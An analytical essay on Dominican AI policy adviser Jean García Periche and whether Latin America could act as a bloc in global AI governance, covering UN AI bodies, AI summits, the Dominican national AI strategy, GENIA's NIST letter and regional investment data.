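# Jean García Periche on Latin America's Part in Global AI Governance

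## Who García Periche is and where international AI rules are made

Jean García Periche is an AI policy adviser and entrepreneur from the Dominican Republic and the president of GENIA Latinoamérica, a company that does AI research and development for the region. He believes the countries that lead in AI will set the rules of the world order for decades. In his view, Latin America mostly buys and uses AI that others build, and it will gain influence over the rules only if its countries build their own AI and act together.

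Global AI governance consists of the treaties, standards, declarations and institutions through which states and others set rules for AI across borders. Most of these rules are voluntary. García Periche's argument is also part of a wider complaint from the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", which Okolo and Raji (2026) use for countries in those regions and the Caribbean "that have experienced socioeconomic marginalization". Both names group countries by a shared disadvantage, but countries within the group may want different things from an international agreement. Brazil and the Dominican Republic, for instance, differ enormously in size and AI capacity.

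### Career and affiliations

GENIA is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its purpose is to include Latin America in the global development of AI, according to the biography that Microsoft (2024) published with an essay by García Periche. In January 2024, Microsoft listed García Periche as co-founder and president. García Periche also uses the title of president in an undated profile at the University of Oxford's Latin American Centre, and adds that GENIA came out of an incubator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. A Global CIO Forum list instead gives García Periche's titles as co-founder and "Chief Government Officer", and the company has a separate chief executive, Felipe Castro Quiles. The titles suggest that García Periche mainly handles GENIA's dealings with governments.

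Their most direct part in public policy came in 2023 with the Dominican Republic's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA in Spanish), which the government's technology office, OGTIC, published. The credits of the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (2023) list García Periche as president of GENIA and as a consultant to the Central American Bank for Economic Integration, a regional development bank. At the launch that October, the bank's country director, Hostos Rizik, spoke about the funds it had approved for the strategy, according to En Segundos' *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023).

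It is hard to tell how much of the ENIA García Periche wrote. The Org's *Jean García Periche*, an undated career profile, describes the consultancy as "developing the region's first national AI strategy". This is generous, because the credits name more than a dozen other people, and President Luis Abinader claimed only that the country was the first in Central America and the Caribbean to launch such a strategy. Chile, Brazil and Colombia already had national AI strategies.

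Abinader also announced at the launch that the government and GENIA had signed a memorandum to create Latam 4.0, a regional AI project. García Periche had consulted on the national strategy, and he also headed a company that became a partner in carrying out its regional goals. GENIA stands to gain from the kind of regional programme he recommends, though nothing in this points to impropriety, and small countries often have few specialists to choose from.

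García Periche's other affiliations are mostly with institutions in the United States. García Periche joined AI Connect, a programme funded by the US State Department and run by the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute in Washington. The Atlantic Council's *About AI Connect* describes the programme's aim as helping low- and middle-income countries take a fuller part in international discussions of AI. The programme offered monthly webinars, regional workshops and travel money for conferences, and it started from the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A second phase had begun by May 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *State Department, Atlantic Council Partner on AI Connect II Program*). The Oxford profile lists the membership in the present tense, but the Stimson Center, another Washington institute, describes the programme in the past tense, so García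 Periche's membership has probably lapsed.

The Stimson Center also ran the Responsible AI fellowship, with funding from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. García Periche was a fellow in 2023, in a group from 14 countries, including Chile, Mexico, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Fellows received a stipend, met online for structured discussions of how AI affects developing countries, and recorded their proposals for the public. The Org still puts the fellowship at the top of its profile, though García Periche's essay from it came out in January 2024. García Periche was previously an AI policy affiliate of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, according to the Oxford profile. Of these roles, only the GENIA presidency looks current at the end of 2026.

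So García Periche entered the international debate largely through programmes that the US government and a large American AI company paid for. The views are still their own, and Microsoft printed a notice under the essay saying that the opinions were the fellow's alone. But the funding is relevant to whom García Periche has been addressing, which shows in their writing.

### García Periche's public statements

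The fullest statement in García Periche's own words is that fellowship essay, "Latin America's rise in AI". Nearly all of the short essay is about building technology: the risks of imported systems, the case for local development, and GENIA's project. It mentions global governance by name only in the last sentence, as something the region could influence once it had become "a significant player". The only official text García Periche cites is H.Res.649, a resolution in the US House of Representatives that calls on the United States to champion a regional AI strategy in the Americas. The essay does not mention the OECD, any AI summit, or any UN body, including UNESCO.

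Newspapers paraphrased García Periche's remarks at the ENIA launch. According to En Segundos, he said the Dominican Republic should see itself as a key regional actor because AI had become a geopolitical matter that would be crucial in defining this century's world order. Diario Digital's *República Dominicana ya cuenta con la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) gave a shorter version of the same point. The two reports agree closely enough to establish the point he made, though not his exact words, and it matches the opening of the essay three months later.

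García Periche also gave a talk, "AI governance in the Global South: Lessons from Latin America", in or before 2024. The only account of it is a class assignment by a student at Utah State University, Everett (2024), in *My Thoughts On*. Everett understood GENIA to favour regulation but to want a product before regulation arrived, and quoted García Periche as preferring "more inequality with less poverty" to more equality with more poverty. Everett worried that GENIA had no plan to keep its system out of the hands of drug cartels or dictators. The essay is weak evidence of what García Periche thinks, since Everett admits to possibly having misunderstood the answers, but the worry is reasonable to raise with anyone who wants to build powerful AI for a whole region quickly.

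García Periche did not necessarily write GENIA's institutional documents. The most relevant is GENIA Latinoamérica's *Response to Request for Information*, a letter Castro Quiles signed to the US standards agency NIST about global technical standards for AI. In it, GENIA Latinoamérica asks NIST to involve regional partners and support the strategy in H.Res.649, arguing that this would put "US influence at the forefront of AI innovation". The letter also refers to the United States as "our country". An official in Brasília or Mexico City might find this pitch rather different from the one in García Periche's essay, where the goal is for Latin America to become an AI power itself.

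García Periche does not assess any of the forums below in these texts. Any claim about what García Periche might want from a particular forum is inferred from their general argument.

### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two AI bodies by a consensus resolution in August 2025. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. An earlier group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, had proposed something similar in 2024. Its members included Craig Ramlal, an engineer at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad and Tobago, and an expert each from Brazil and Argentina.

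The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. They assess existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and produce a yearly report, which is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. When the Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against, so Latin American governments disagreed even about who should sit on an advisory panel.

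The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart of the panel. It is open to every member state, as well as to companies, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Governments use it to compare their approaches and discuss cooperation. The co-chairs then write a summary, but the Dialogue cannot adopt rules or bind anyone.

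This is the easiest forum for a small country to enter because no invitation is required, but a government can speak there at length and change very little. Both UN bodies cover only civilian AI, so the regional treaty on autonomous weapons that García Periche promotes would have to be taken up elsewhere.

### The AI summits

The AI summits are a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. They have no charter or permanent membership. The host government chooses the theme, invites the guests and drafts the declaration, and states then decide whether to sign. The declarations are not binding, but the summits give participants access to the heads of government and the chief executives of the leading AI companies who attend.

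Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American states among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025) includes a photograph of Peru's prime minister arriving for the leaders' dinner there. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attended, and more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

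The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science of AI risk first published in full in January 2025. About 30 governments, including those of Brazil, Chile and Mexico but not the Dominican Republic, each nominated an expert to advise its writers.

### UNESCO and the OECD

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the broadest text. Nearly every state in the world belongs to UNESCO, including those of Latin America. Its members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation covers matters such as human rights, privacy, the environment and human oversight of AI systems. Members are supposed to report on how they apply it, but a government that ignores it faces no penalty. In October 2023 governments from the region met in Chile and adopted the Santiago Declaration, which builds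 on UNESCO's text and calls for closer regional cooperation. The United States and Nicaragua have given notice that they will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

The OECD is much smaller, with 38 mostly rich member countries. Its Latin American members are Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. It adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Non-members can also adhere to them, as Argentina, Brazil and Peru did at the start. These principles are not binding either, but lawmakers borrow from them. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding and carries heavy fines, defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's. Countries that help the OECD settle a definition may thus shape laws far beyond their borders, but the Dominican Republic is not a member and has no seat in those discussions.

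Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, considers texts of this sort useful references but says countries too often copy them as templates because they have little else to work from. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reviewed ten governments in the region for *AI Governance in Latin America* and concluded that no single framework fits all of them, and that each has to adapt what its neighbours have done. This concern about copied laws is close to García Periche's worry about imported AI systems.

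### Binding rules and regional seats

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a legally binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations as observers. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and they have wide choice in how to apply it. Otherwise, the rules that companies in Latin America must obey come from national parliaments. Levy Daniel notes that a growing number of these have drafted or passed AI bills.

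Latin American governments take part individually in nearly all of these forums. The European Union signed the Bletchley and Paris texts in its own name, alongside its member states, and the African Union's executive commission also signed the Paris text. No Latin American organisation signed either text. The region's states have a common group at the UN, but they use it mainly to share out candidacies and seats, and it has no agreed position on AI.

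## The argument for a joint Latin American voice

García Periche's public statements contain parts of an argument for a joint Latin American position on AI, but none of them lays it out from start to finish. Put together, it has three premises:

1. AI is a geopolitical matter that will help define the rules of this century's world order. (Documented: García Periche said this at the ENIA launch in October 2023.)
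2. States that are absent when others write the rules end up living under rules made for somebody else. (Reconstructed.)
3. No Latin American state carries enough weight alone, but the region together does. (Reconstructed.)

The conclusion is that Latin America should integrate and negotiate as a regional bloc, a group of neighbouring states with one agreed position. García Periche is on record only about integration. In the University of Oxford profile, García Periche lists "fostering regional integration in Latin America" as a research interest, next to "applying artificial intelligence to global governance". The second interest is about using AI to govern, which is a different subject from governing AI. The closest García Periche comes to proposing joint negotiation is the treaty on autonomous weapons.

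### AI and the world order

The news reports of the 2023 remark probably all come from one government press release. An English version, Dominican Republic Live's *Abinader heads launch of National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, credits the presidency's website and matches En Segundos almost sentence for sentence, so the wording may be a press officer's. García Periche was talking about the Dominican Republic's place in the region, and applying the remark to Latin America's place in the world is part of the reconstruction.

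The premise is easy to accept as a factual claim. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) cite 2025 private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. They argue that whoever controls computing power, capital and models has an advantage in shaping the rules.

The trouble is that this advantage does not come through summits or UN meetings. In Cai and Guan's account, the United States shapes the rules through its AI companies, cloud services and export controls on chips, while the European Union uses a law that companies must obey to sell in Europe. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues add in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, that governments and AI companies now make many of the most important decisions in bilateral deals. So AI could well define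 the world order while the forums that Latin America wants to influence have little effect on it.

### Who was shut out

A government can lack a seat, have a seat but no influence, or have influence over a text that isn't binding. A bloc would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

The most direct complaint about the recent summits comes from Sequera Buzarquis, in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC. TEDIC took part in meetings around the 2026 New Delhi summit. Sequera Buzarquis says the organisers of that summit and the 2025 Paris summit kept civil society groups away from the negotiating tables. Speakers in New Delhi often used the term "Global South", but as a label that outsiders had attached to a very mixed group of countries.

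This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from an organisation that campaigns for a larger role for groups like itself, and it concerns civil society, not states. Sequera Buzarquis also writes that Latin America as a whole "remains excluded from the spaces where the rules" take shape. This overstates the exclusion of governments, since several from the region took part in both summits. A bloc of governments would not by itself help the people Sequera Buzarquis describes, and it could leave them worse off if ministers settled the common position among themselves.

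Some states do lack seats, as the Dominican Republic does at the OECD. A bloc would help most in such cases, since a small country could put its view to a neighbour that has a seat. But the problem is shrinking, because every government can now attend the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the summits have grown.

A country's lack of influence once it has a seat is harder to document, because a list of signatories does not show who changed the text. The summit host writes the draft, which already puts most other countries at a disadvantage. When the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, people questioned how much the statement mattered without them, which few would have done if Uruguay had declined. Cai and Guan similarly argue that getting developing countries to sign is easy, but giving them the means to evaluate models, regulate government purchases, build datasets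 and obtain computing power is much harder.

The clearest cases of Latin American influence over non-binding texts are at the UN. Ambassadors from Costa Rica and El Salvador, both small countries, had leading roles in setting up the two AI bodies and chairing the first Dialogue. They did this without a bloc, which counts somewhat against the idea that no state in the region matters alone, though a chair is supposed to run the discussion fairly and can't easily push a national position. However, the bodies they helped set up cannot adopt rules.

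Sequera Buzarquis considers this the most serious weakness of the current system, which has no enforcement and no independent body to check compliance. Sequera Buzarquis also writes that no binding multilateral treaty exists, which overlooks the Council of Europe's convention. A bloc cannot fix any of this, because agreement among thirty governments on a declaration's wording does not make it enforceable.

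The best evidence that absent states live under other people's rules comes from national parliaments. Levy Daniel found in February 2025 that the EU's AI Act had visibly shaped most AI bills in the region. Like the European law, bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay sort AI systems by level of risk and attach duties to each level. This approach may not suit the countries adopting it. Sequera Buzarquis points out that such frameworks assume mature institutions and stable administrations, which Paraguay and many other countries lack.

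But legislators in these countries chose to copy the AI Act, and no reform of the global forums would have given them a vote in the European Parliament. Levy Daniel also describes a Costa Rican bill written entirely by ChatGPT, which looks to me more like a sign that the legislature lacked specialists than a sign of exclusion. Brazil also started from the European model, but its Senate passed its bill after three years of discussion with the groups it would affect, and Levy Daniel rates it among the most developed in the region. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form: countries that lack the capacity to write their own rules tend to borrow them, whether or not they had a say in the original.

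### How much the region weighs

At the ENIA launch, María Isabel Mejía of CAF, a regional development bank, said that Latin America's economy exceeded $5 trillion, making the region as a whole the fourth-largest economy in the world. The ranking holds if the European Union is counted as one economy, which puts Latin America behind the United States, China and the EU. The claim is Mejía's, not García Periche's, but it supports the argument for a joint voice.

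*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) puts the region's share of world AI investment at 1.12%. The index is a yearly comparison of countries by Chile's national AI centre and the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC). The region's share of AI use is much larger, according to an ECLAC estimate reported by eTrade for all.

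| Measure | Latin America and the Caribbean's share of the world total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI tools | 14% | eTrade for all |
| Internet users | 11% | eTrade for all |
| Population | 8.8% | Soto and colleagues |
| Economic output | 6.6% | Soto and colleagues |
| AI investment | 1.12% | Soto and colleagues |

The region's share of investment is 1.12%, but it would be 6.6% if investment followed economic size. The region therefore invests about a sixth of what its economy would suggest, and about an eighth of what its population would. In the same volume, the head of ECLAC gives a milder estimate of a quarter of what the region's economic weight would imply, but even that would put its share at only about 1.7%.

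The dollar amounts are no more encouraging. Soto and colleagues welcome private announcements of more than $8 billion for data centres in the region over the next ten years. American private AI investment in 2025 was about 36 times that. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Mejía described a $5 trillion economy and cited a projection that AI would generate $500 billion, a tenth of that amount, in Latin America by 2030. It is hard to see how this level of investment would produce that much.

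Pooling would hardly increase the computing power behind a joint Latin American voice. Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), a report on the 2026 edition of the index. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), which covers the same edition, reports that Germany has about 29 times as much as Brazil. Adding the other 19 countries in the index to Brazil raises the total by less than 9%, so Germany would still have nearly 27 times as much as all of them together. If bargaining power follows computing power, a Latin American bloc would be almost as weak as Brazil alone.

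However, I don't think influence over AI rules follows computing power that closely. China's private AI investment was about 4% of America's, but its influence over AI rules is surely a much larger share of America's. The investment figure leaves out state spending, which matters a great deal in China. The European Union is a stronger counterexample. It trails the United States badly in AI, yet parliaments in Bogotá and Lima copy its law. Its power comes from a large market with one set of rules, which companies must follow if they want access.

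Latin America has the users for something similar. Its share of visits to AI tools is larger than its share of internet users, and Soto and colleagues put its share of the market for AI applications at between 15% and 20%. But according to TeleSemana, only 27.6% of large companies in the region have adopted AI, along with 12.8% of medium-sized ones and 6.8% of small ones. An AI company facing a difficult Latin American rule would compare the cost of obeying it with what it earns in the region, which may not be much yet.

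More importantly, the European Union can pass a law that binds all its members. A Latin American bloc that only agreed on joint statements would have the market but no way to restrict access to it. The European example therefore supports much deeper integration than presenting a common position at a summit.

The region's 33 states also have about 17% of the votes in the UN General Assembly, a larger share than the region has of anything in the table. If they voted together, other countries would have reason to seek their support on questions such as who sits on the scientific panel. Paraguay's vote against the panel's first members shows that they do not yet vote together.

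The other half of the premise, that no state has enough weight alone, is truer of some countries than of others. The index's 2026 edition concluded that no country in the region could become technologically self-sufficient alone. This is obvious for the Dominican Republic, which scored 45.1 points against Chile's 71.4 and ranked tenth of 20 countries, according to Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026). A Dominican adviser therefore has good reason to want a bloc. Brazil already attends the main meetings, and in a bloc it would supply nearly all of the computing power while giving up some freedom to set its own line. It would need to be persuaded, perhaps by the extra votes and the standing that comes with speaking for a whole region.

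### Whether the region can agree

The three premises support the conclusion only if Latin American governments also want similar enough things to hold a common position. Cai and Guan doubt this for the Global South generally. They don't expect a "third pole" beside the great powers in the near term, because countries differ too much in capability, in whose technology they depend on, and in how they want to regulate.

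Their classification also divides Latin America. They group Brazil with India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as states that seek autonomy in technology and rules. They group Caribbean nations with the Pacific islands, as states that mostly work within international organisations' frameworks. By this classification, García Periche's country and the region's largest power want different things from a negotiation.

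Cai and Guan reply that countries can coordinate on single issues without forming a permanent bloc. They suggest affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They also think regional organisations can turn scattered national demands into a common agenda, and cite the African Union, the South-East Asian group ASEAN, and BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil. None of these is a Latin American organisation. A Chinese university published their work for a conference in Shanghai, and the view that developing countries need capability more than seats suits a government that offers them technology. I still find the point about single issues persuasive, because governments that disagree would have to settle far fewer differences.

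The objection from fragmentation is more specific to the region. Ebner and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts on AI risk and compared Latin America with the African Union's members. Africa has a regional framework for coordinating on AI, which Latin America lacks. Ebner and colleagues think binding regional agreements are unlikely in the short term because of fragmented institutions, political uncertainty, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology companies. They recommend starting with non-binding agreements, for example on a common list of risks and a shared system for reporting incidents.

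The region has many non-binding texts on AI. Levy Daniel lists the Montevideo Declaration of 2024, which came out of a meeting of 20 countries and included a roadmap for the following year. He also lists the Cartagena Declaration, which 17 countries adopted. SciDev.Net, in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, reported on a plan that 20 countries had agreed, with a new expert group to combat disinformation. Levy Daniel worries that nothing holds governments to these promises, and that a new administration can drop what the last one signed. Governments also disagree about regulation. Brazil leaned towards it at the time, while Argentina's government was advertising the lack of it to attract investors.

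About 85% of the countries in the 2026 index have a national AI strategy, but TeleSemana reported that only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs. Governments that do not fund their own plans may not commit much to a regional one.

The best evidence on the other side is eLAC2028, a regional agenda for digital policy and AI that ECLAC coordinates. Governments adopted it on 2 December 2026 at a ministerial conference in São Paulo. Twenty-four countries approved it, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026), and Brazil took over the presidency of the process. The conference was the tenth in its series, so the process has outlasted many changes of government, which partly answers Levy Daniel's worry.

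The agenda has 36 objectives, as 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) reported. They concern the capacity and infrastructure that AI needs, and the social and economic changes it brings. This is close to García Periche's order of priorities, in which the region builds first and gains influence over the rules later. The agenda is not a negotiating position, but in São Paulo, Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division for productive development, argued that Latin America should speak "con una sola voz" (with one voice) in international forums on AI, despite its ideological differences. As a UN official, he can't commit any government to that.

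## What the region would ask for and what it would bring

To take a joint position on AI, Latin American governments would have to agree on what to demand and what to contribute. Their demands, which other countries or companies would have to grant, would include seats in standards bodies, access to computing power and technical standards that suit the region's languages. The region would itself supply contributions such as data, trained people, data centres and its own rules. The difference matters to a region with little power, because it can withhold its contributions even if others ignore its demands.

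García Periche makes hardly any demands in public statements. The detailed proposals are in the Dominican government's ENIA and in GENIA's letter to the US standards agency NIST. García Periche has worked with both the government and GENIA.

### The Dominican plan for a regional hub

OGTIC set three aims for the Dominican Republic in the ENIA: to modernise its industry, depend less on foreign technology and servers, and become a regional hub for AI. The plan's four pillars are the use of AI in government, a talent hub, a data hub, and "regional scale", which extends the other three to the rest of Latin America.

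The talent hub, #YoSoyFuturoRD, would be a coalition of companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups that trains people and runs research projects. OGTIC planned to certify 10,000 students in basic AI skills, open a master's degree in AI at the main public university, and build a database of accomplished Dominicans abroad. It also planned a diploma in technology and foreign policy for diplomats. The diploma is a small item, but it would help the most directly in negotiations, since a small foreign ministry has few people who can follow a technical text.

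The Dominican government would borrow from multilateral banks to buy graphics processors and supercomputers for the data hub. It would then sell storage and processing to neighbouring countries, so their data stayed in the region. OGTIC scheduled this for 2023 to 2025. Brazil still has nearly all of the region's processing capacity, so the Dominican Republic isn't yet the region's supplier.

The fourth pillar has seven projects in the action plan.

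| Project | Purpose | Planned for |
|---|---|---|
| Latam 4.0 | A coalition to carry out a regional AI strategy | 2023–2030 |
| Latin American Council for Innovation and Knowledge | An international agency for joint AI research | 2024 |
| Regional council on AI ethics | An active Dominican part in a body promoted by UNESCO and the development bank CAF | 2023–2025 |
| Agreement between OGTIC and the foreign ministry | A foreign policy that promotes AI | 2023 |
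| Regional data repository | Shared data on health, the environment and migration | 2024–2030 |
| Cross-border interoperability | Common standards for exchanging data | 2025–2027 |
| Agreement in the Americas | Defence of democratic values in AI development | 2023–2025 |

Most of these measures would build capacity. The ethics council, the agreement in the Americas and part of the foreign policy concern rules, but OGTIC asks very little of other governments, and the country mostly promises to take part in existing forums. The plan therefore consists almost entirely of contributions, which fits García Periche's order of priorities.

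Like most of the region's national AI strategies, it also lacks a budget. OGTIC writes that funding will concentrate on the first three pillars, which don't include the regional one. In one overview, OGTIC also seems to confuse the meaning of "regional scale", describing it as making sure that no corner of the country falls behind, as if the regions were Dominican provinces.

OGTIC says two development banks supported the drafting. CAF advised on method, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration paid for an expert in AI policy. That expert was almost certainly García Periche, who was a consultant for the Central American bank. The credits also seem to list García Periche first among the contributors of technical content, ahead of OGTIC's director and staff. Officials reviewed and edited the text, and the government took comments from working groups and an open consultation.

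The introduction's passage on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every mental task, looks like García Periche's work. It cites a survey in which half of the experts expected superintelligence by 2040, and OGTIC concludes that countries need an international consensus on how to encourage or regulate developers. A plan for school courses and public procurement hardly needs this subject, but García Periche's University of Oxford profile lists transhumanism and virtual minds as research interests, which suggests but doesn't prove who drafted the passage.

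### What became of Latam 4.0 and GENIA

The October 2023 memorandum described Latam 4.0 as a coalition of the Dominican government, companies, universities and civil society groups, according to Dominican Republic Live. In the ENIA, OGTIC gave it the jobs of agreeing a regional AI strategy with other countries and promoting exports of advanced industry across Latin America. The two jobs can go together, but the second might make neighbouring countries wonder whether they were joining as partners or as customers.

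Honduras did join, giving the project a real second partner. Marcasur's *Honduras Joins LATAM 4.0*, an undated note by a Honduran law firm, describes an agreement between the two governments to set up AI hubs and train 1,000 young people, 500 from each country. The Honduran science minister, Luther C. Harry, called the project a path to "technological sovereignty". The law firm added that Honduras had limited infrastructure, resources and data quality. Training 1,000 people is a modest start for a project meant to cover a region of more than 600 million, and it is unclear how many trainees began or finished the course.

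GENIA's current status is unclear. A promotional profile of Felipe Castro Quiles on Thinkers360, a directory of business speakers, has entries up to June 2026. It lists him as founder and chief executive of GENIA Americas Corporation, and gives the company's founding date as 2026 and its address as Jacksonville, Florida. The profile still lists Latam 4.0, but not GENIA Latinoamérica. The new company could be a successor, a new name or a separate business, and García Periche's title of president may be out of date.

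The Dominican government has meanwhile gone ahead with training on a much larger scale. In September 2026, President Abinader launched RD Inteligente, a free programme that aims to teach a million people to use AI (Cueva Valenzuela, 2026, *Gobierno se propone capacitar a un millón de personas en inteligencia artificial*). That is a hundred times the ENIA's target for certificates. The courses run from basic literacy to specialisation, and most participants will presumably stop at the basics. A population that uses AI well is valuable, but it doesn't give a country engineers who can build models or argue over a technical standard.

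### Standards, and who invites the region

GENIA's clearest demand is in its letter to NIST. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the US government to plan how it would work with other countries on technical standards for AI. NIST asked the public for comments, and Castro Quiles replied for GENIA.

GENIA Latinoamérica asked for three main things. Developers should collect and process data in ways that respect cultural differences and represent people fairly. Standards should account for groups that AI developers tend to overlook, including the growing Hispanic population of the United States. The US State Department should bring in experts from the rest of the Americas to help shape the guidelines.

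The first two requests are reasonable, but too general for a standards agency to use. Castro Quiles doesn't propose a test for whether a dataset represents Hondurans fairly, or name an existing standard that fails them. The third request is more specific, and it shows that GENIA envisioned Latin American experts contributing to an American plan at the State Department's invitation.

In the letter, Castro Quiles writes that including regional partners keeps AI in line with "economic progress and Western values", and calls the hemisphere's diverse populations "a prime resource for AI development and research". GENIA offered this resource without asking for terms in return, although OGTIC had warned in the ENIA of "digital colonisation", in which large technology companies extract people's data and give them almost nothing for it.

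This is a request for a place within a US-led order. A company writing to a US agency can be expected to appeal to US interests, so the letter may be weak evidence of how GENIA talks to Latin American governments. But García Periche's own essay cites the same congressional resolution, so Castro Quiles isn't alone in wanting American leadership. The ENIA has a milder version, in which OGTIC wanted to integrate with countries that share democratic values and to work through the Alliance for Development in Democracy, a group the Dominican Republic founded with Costa Rica and Panama. That would make for a more independent voice, but it would presumably leave out Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, and so wouldn't represent the whole region.

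The larger problem with GENIA's approach is that it depends on who governs in Washington. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Latin American experts who hold seats by US invitation can lose them when the administration changes.

In July 2026, a group of Latin American organisations instead sent a joint position, Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), to the secretariat of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Thirty civil society and academic organisations from ten countries contributed through a survey, a webinar and a meeting in Santo Domingo, and 18 endorsed the final text. The Globethics (2026) agenda for that meeting lists a welcome from OGTIC's director, Edgar Batista, but no government signed the position.

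The signatories explain that the region has so little influence on technical standards because the work takes years of steady attendance, the documents are almost all in English, and richer countries send more people. They ask for public money to keep Latin American delegates in the main standards bodies, such as ISO and the UN's telecommunications agency, along with language support and places for academics and civil society. This is a better demand than GENIA's because the signatories identify the obstacles and their proposal would give the region its own delegates.

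The two positions still have much in common. Both sides want data that represents the region, and Globethics accepts NIST's frameworks as a common basis for safety if Latin American experts help to define and apply them. The civil society text is also only partly regional. Globethics is a Geneva-based foundation that worked on it through its regional centre in Argentina, and the endorsers include the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington and several of its leaders.

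They differ most over what the region should get for its contributions. The signatories list its languages and cultures, its renewable energy and its experience with AI ethics as strengths. They also count the workers who label data and moderate content, often in precarious jobs, and the land and water used for data centres, all of which the region already supplies on poor terms. They want leading AI companies to help pay for collections of text in indigenous and creole languages. Companies would need a community's consent before using its cultural heritage, and would share the benefits if they made money from it. Rules like these would make data something to bargain with. Their weak point is enforcement, because the Global Dialogue cannot make a company pay and companies have already collected much of what is on the open web.

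### Product first or rules first

The civil society organisations also want binding law. Globethics calls for an international instrument with a monitoring body, impact assessments before anyone deploys an AI system, and regulators who can suspend or withdraw such systems. GENIA seems to have preferred a different order.

In a student essay dated 22 September 2024, Everett reported from García Periche's talk that the product was to come first, with a working test version due that December. García Periche may have reasoned that a region with no products of its own would be writing rules for other people's products, and that large foreign companies could comply more easily than a local start-up. This reasoning is inferred, but the ENIA has a similar sequence. OGTIC planned a committee for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new systems, to work out how best to regulate AI.

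Everett thinks a product that close to testing could already do harm if cartels or dictators got hold of it, and adds that a public benefit corporation still has shareholders, who might sell to the highest bidder. Everett also left the talk without assurances on data privacy. The essay considers the matter largely in terms of US security, and Everett concedes that much of it is speculative.

The worry about cartels seems overstated for a language model. By 2024 anyone could download capable models for free, so a criminal group had little need for GENIA's. That would change only if the regional model were much better than the free ones or had access to sensitive data.

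Authoritarian use is a more serious concern, because the regional plan went well beyond a chatbot. OGTIC wanted governments to pool data, partly to make migration control more efficient. Its main regional safeguard was to choose democratic partners, along with general commitments to privacy and security. But a government that is democratic when it joins may not be after the next election, and it would already have the data. The civil society text also raises concerns about facial recognition in the Dominican Republic, and cites an index by the Center for AI and Digital Policy that gives the country 5 points on AI and democratic values, against 10 for Uruguay.

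The two approaches are closer than they look. A company could build a product before a law exists and still submit it to an independent assessment before release. If GENIA had offered to do this, it would have answered much of Everett's objection without giving up the head start.

### A regional model led from Chile

Latam-GPT, an open language model for the region, comes closest to what GENIA wanted. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, leads its development with more than 50 institutions, according to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The model's training data includes the region's literature, newspapers, academic research and government records, according to the trade magazine Intelligent CIO LATAM.

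CENIA's aims are very close to García Periche's for GENIA's project. When Costa Rica joined, CENIA's Mónica Soto said the model should reflect the region's cultures and languages and let Latin Americans be active participants in AI, as quoted in El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project*. CENIA has also brought institutions from many countries into one technical project, as Latam 4.0 set out to do.

But a public research effort raises fewer of Everett's questions about shareholders, and outsiders can inspect an open model more easily than a company's. CENIA also endorsed the July 2026 position, so it is building a model and asking for binding rules at the same time. This suggests that the region doesn't have to do one before the other.

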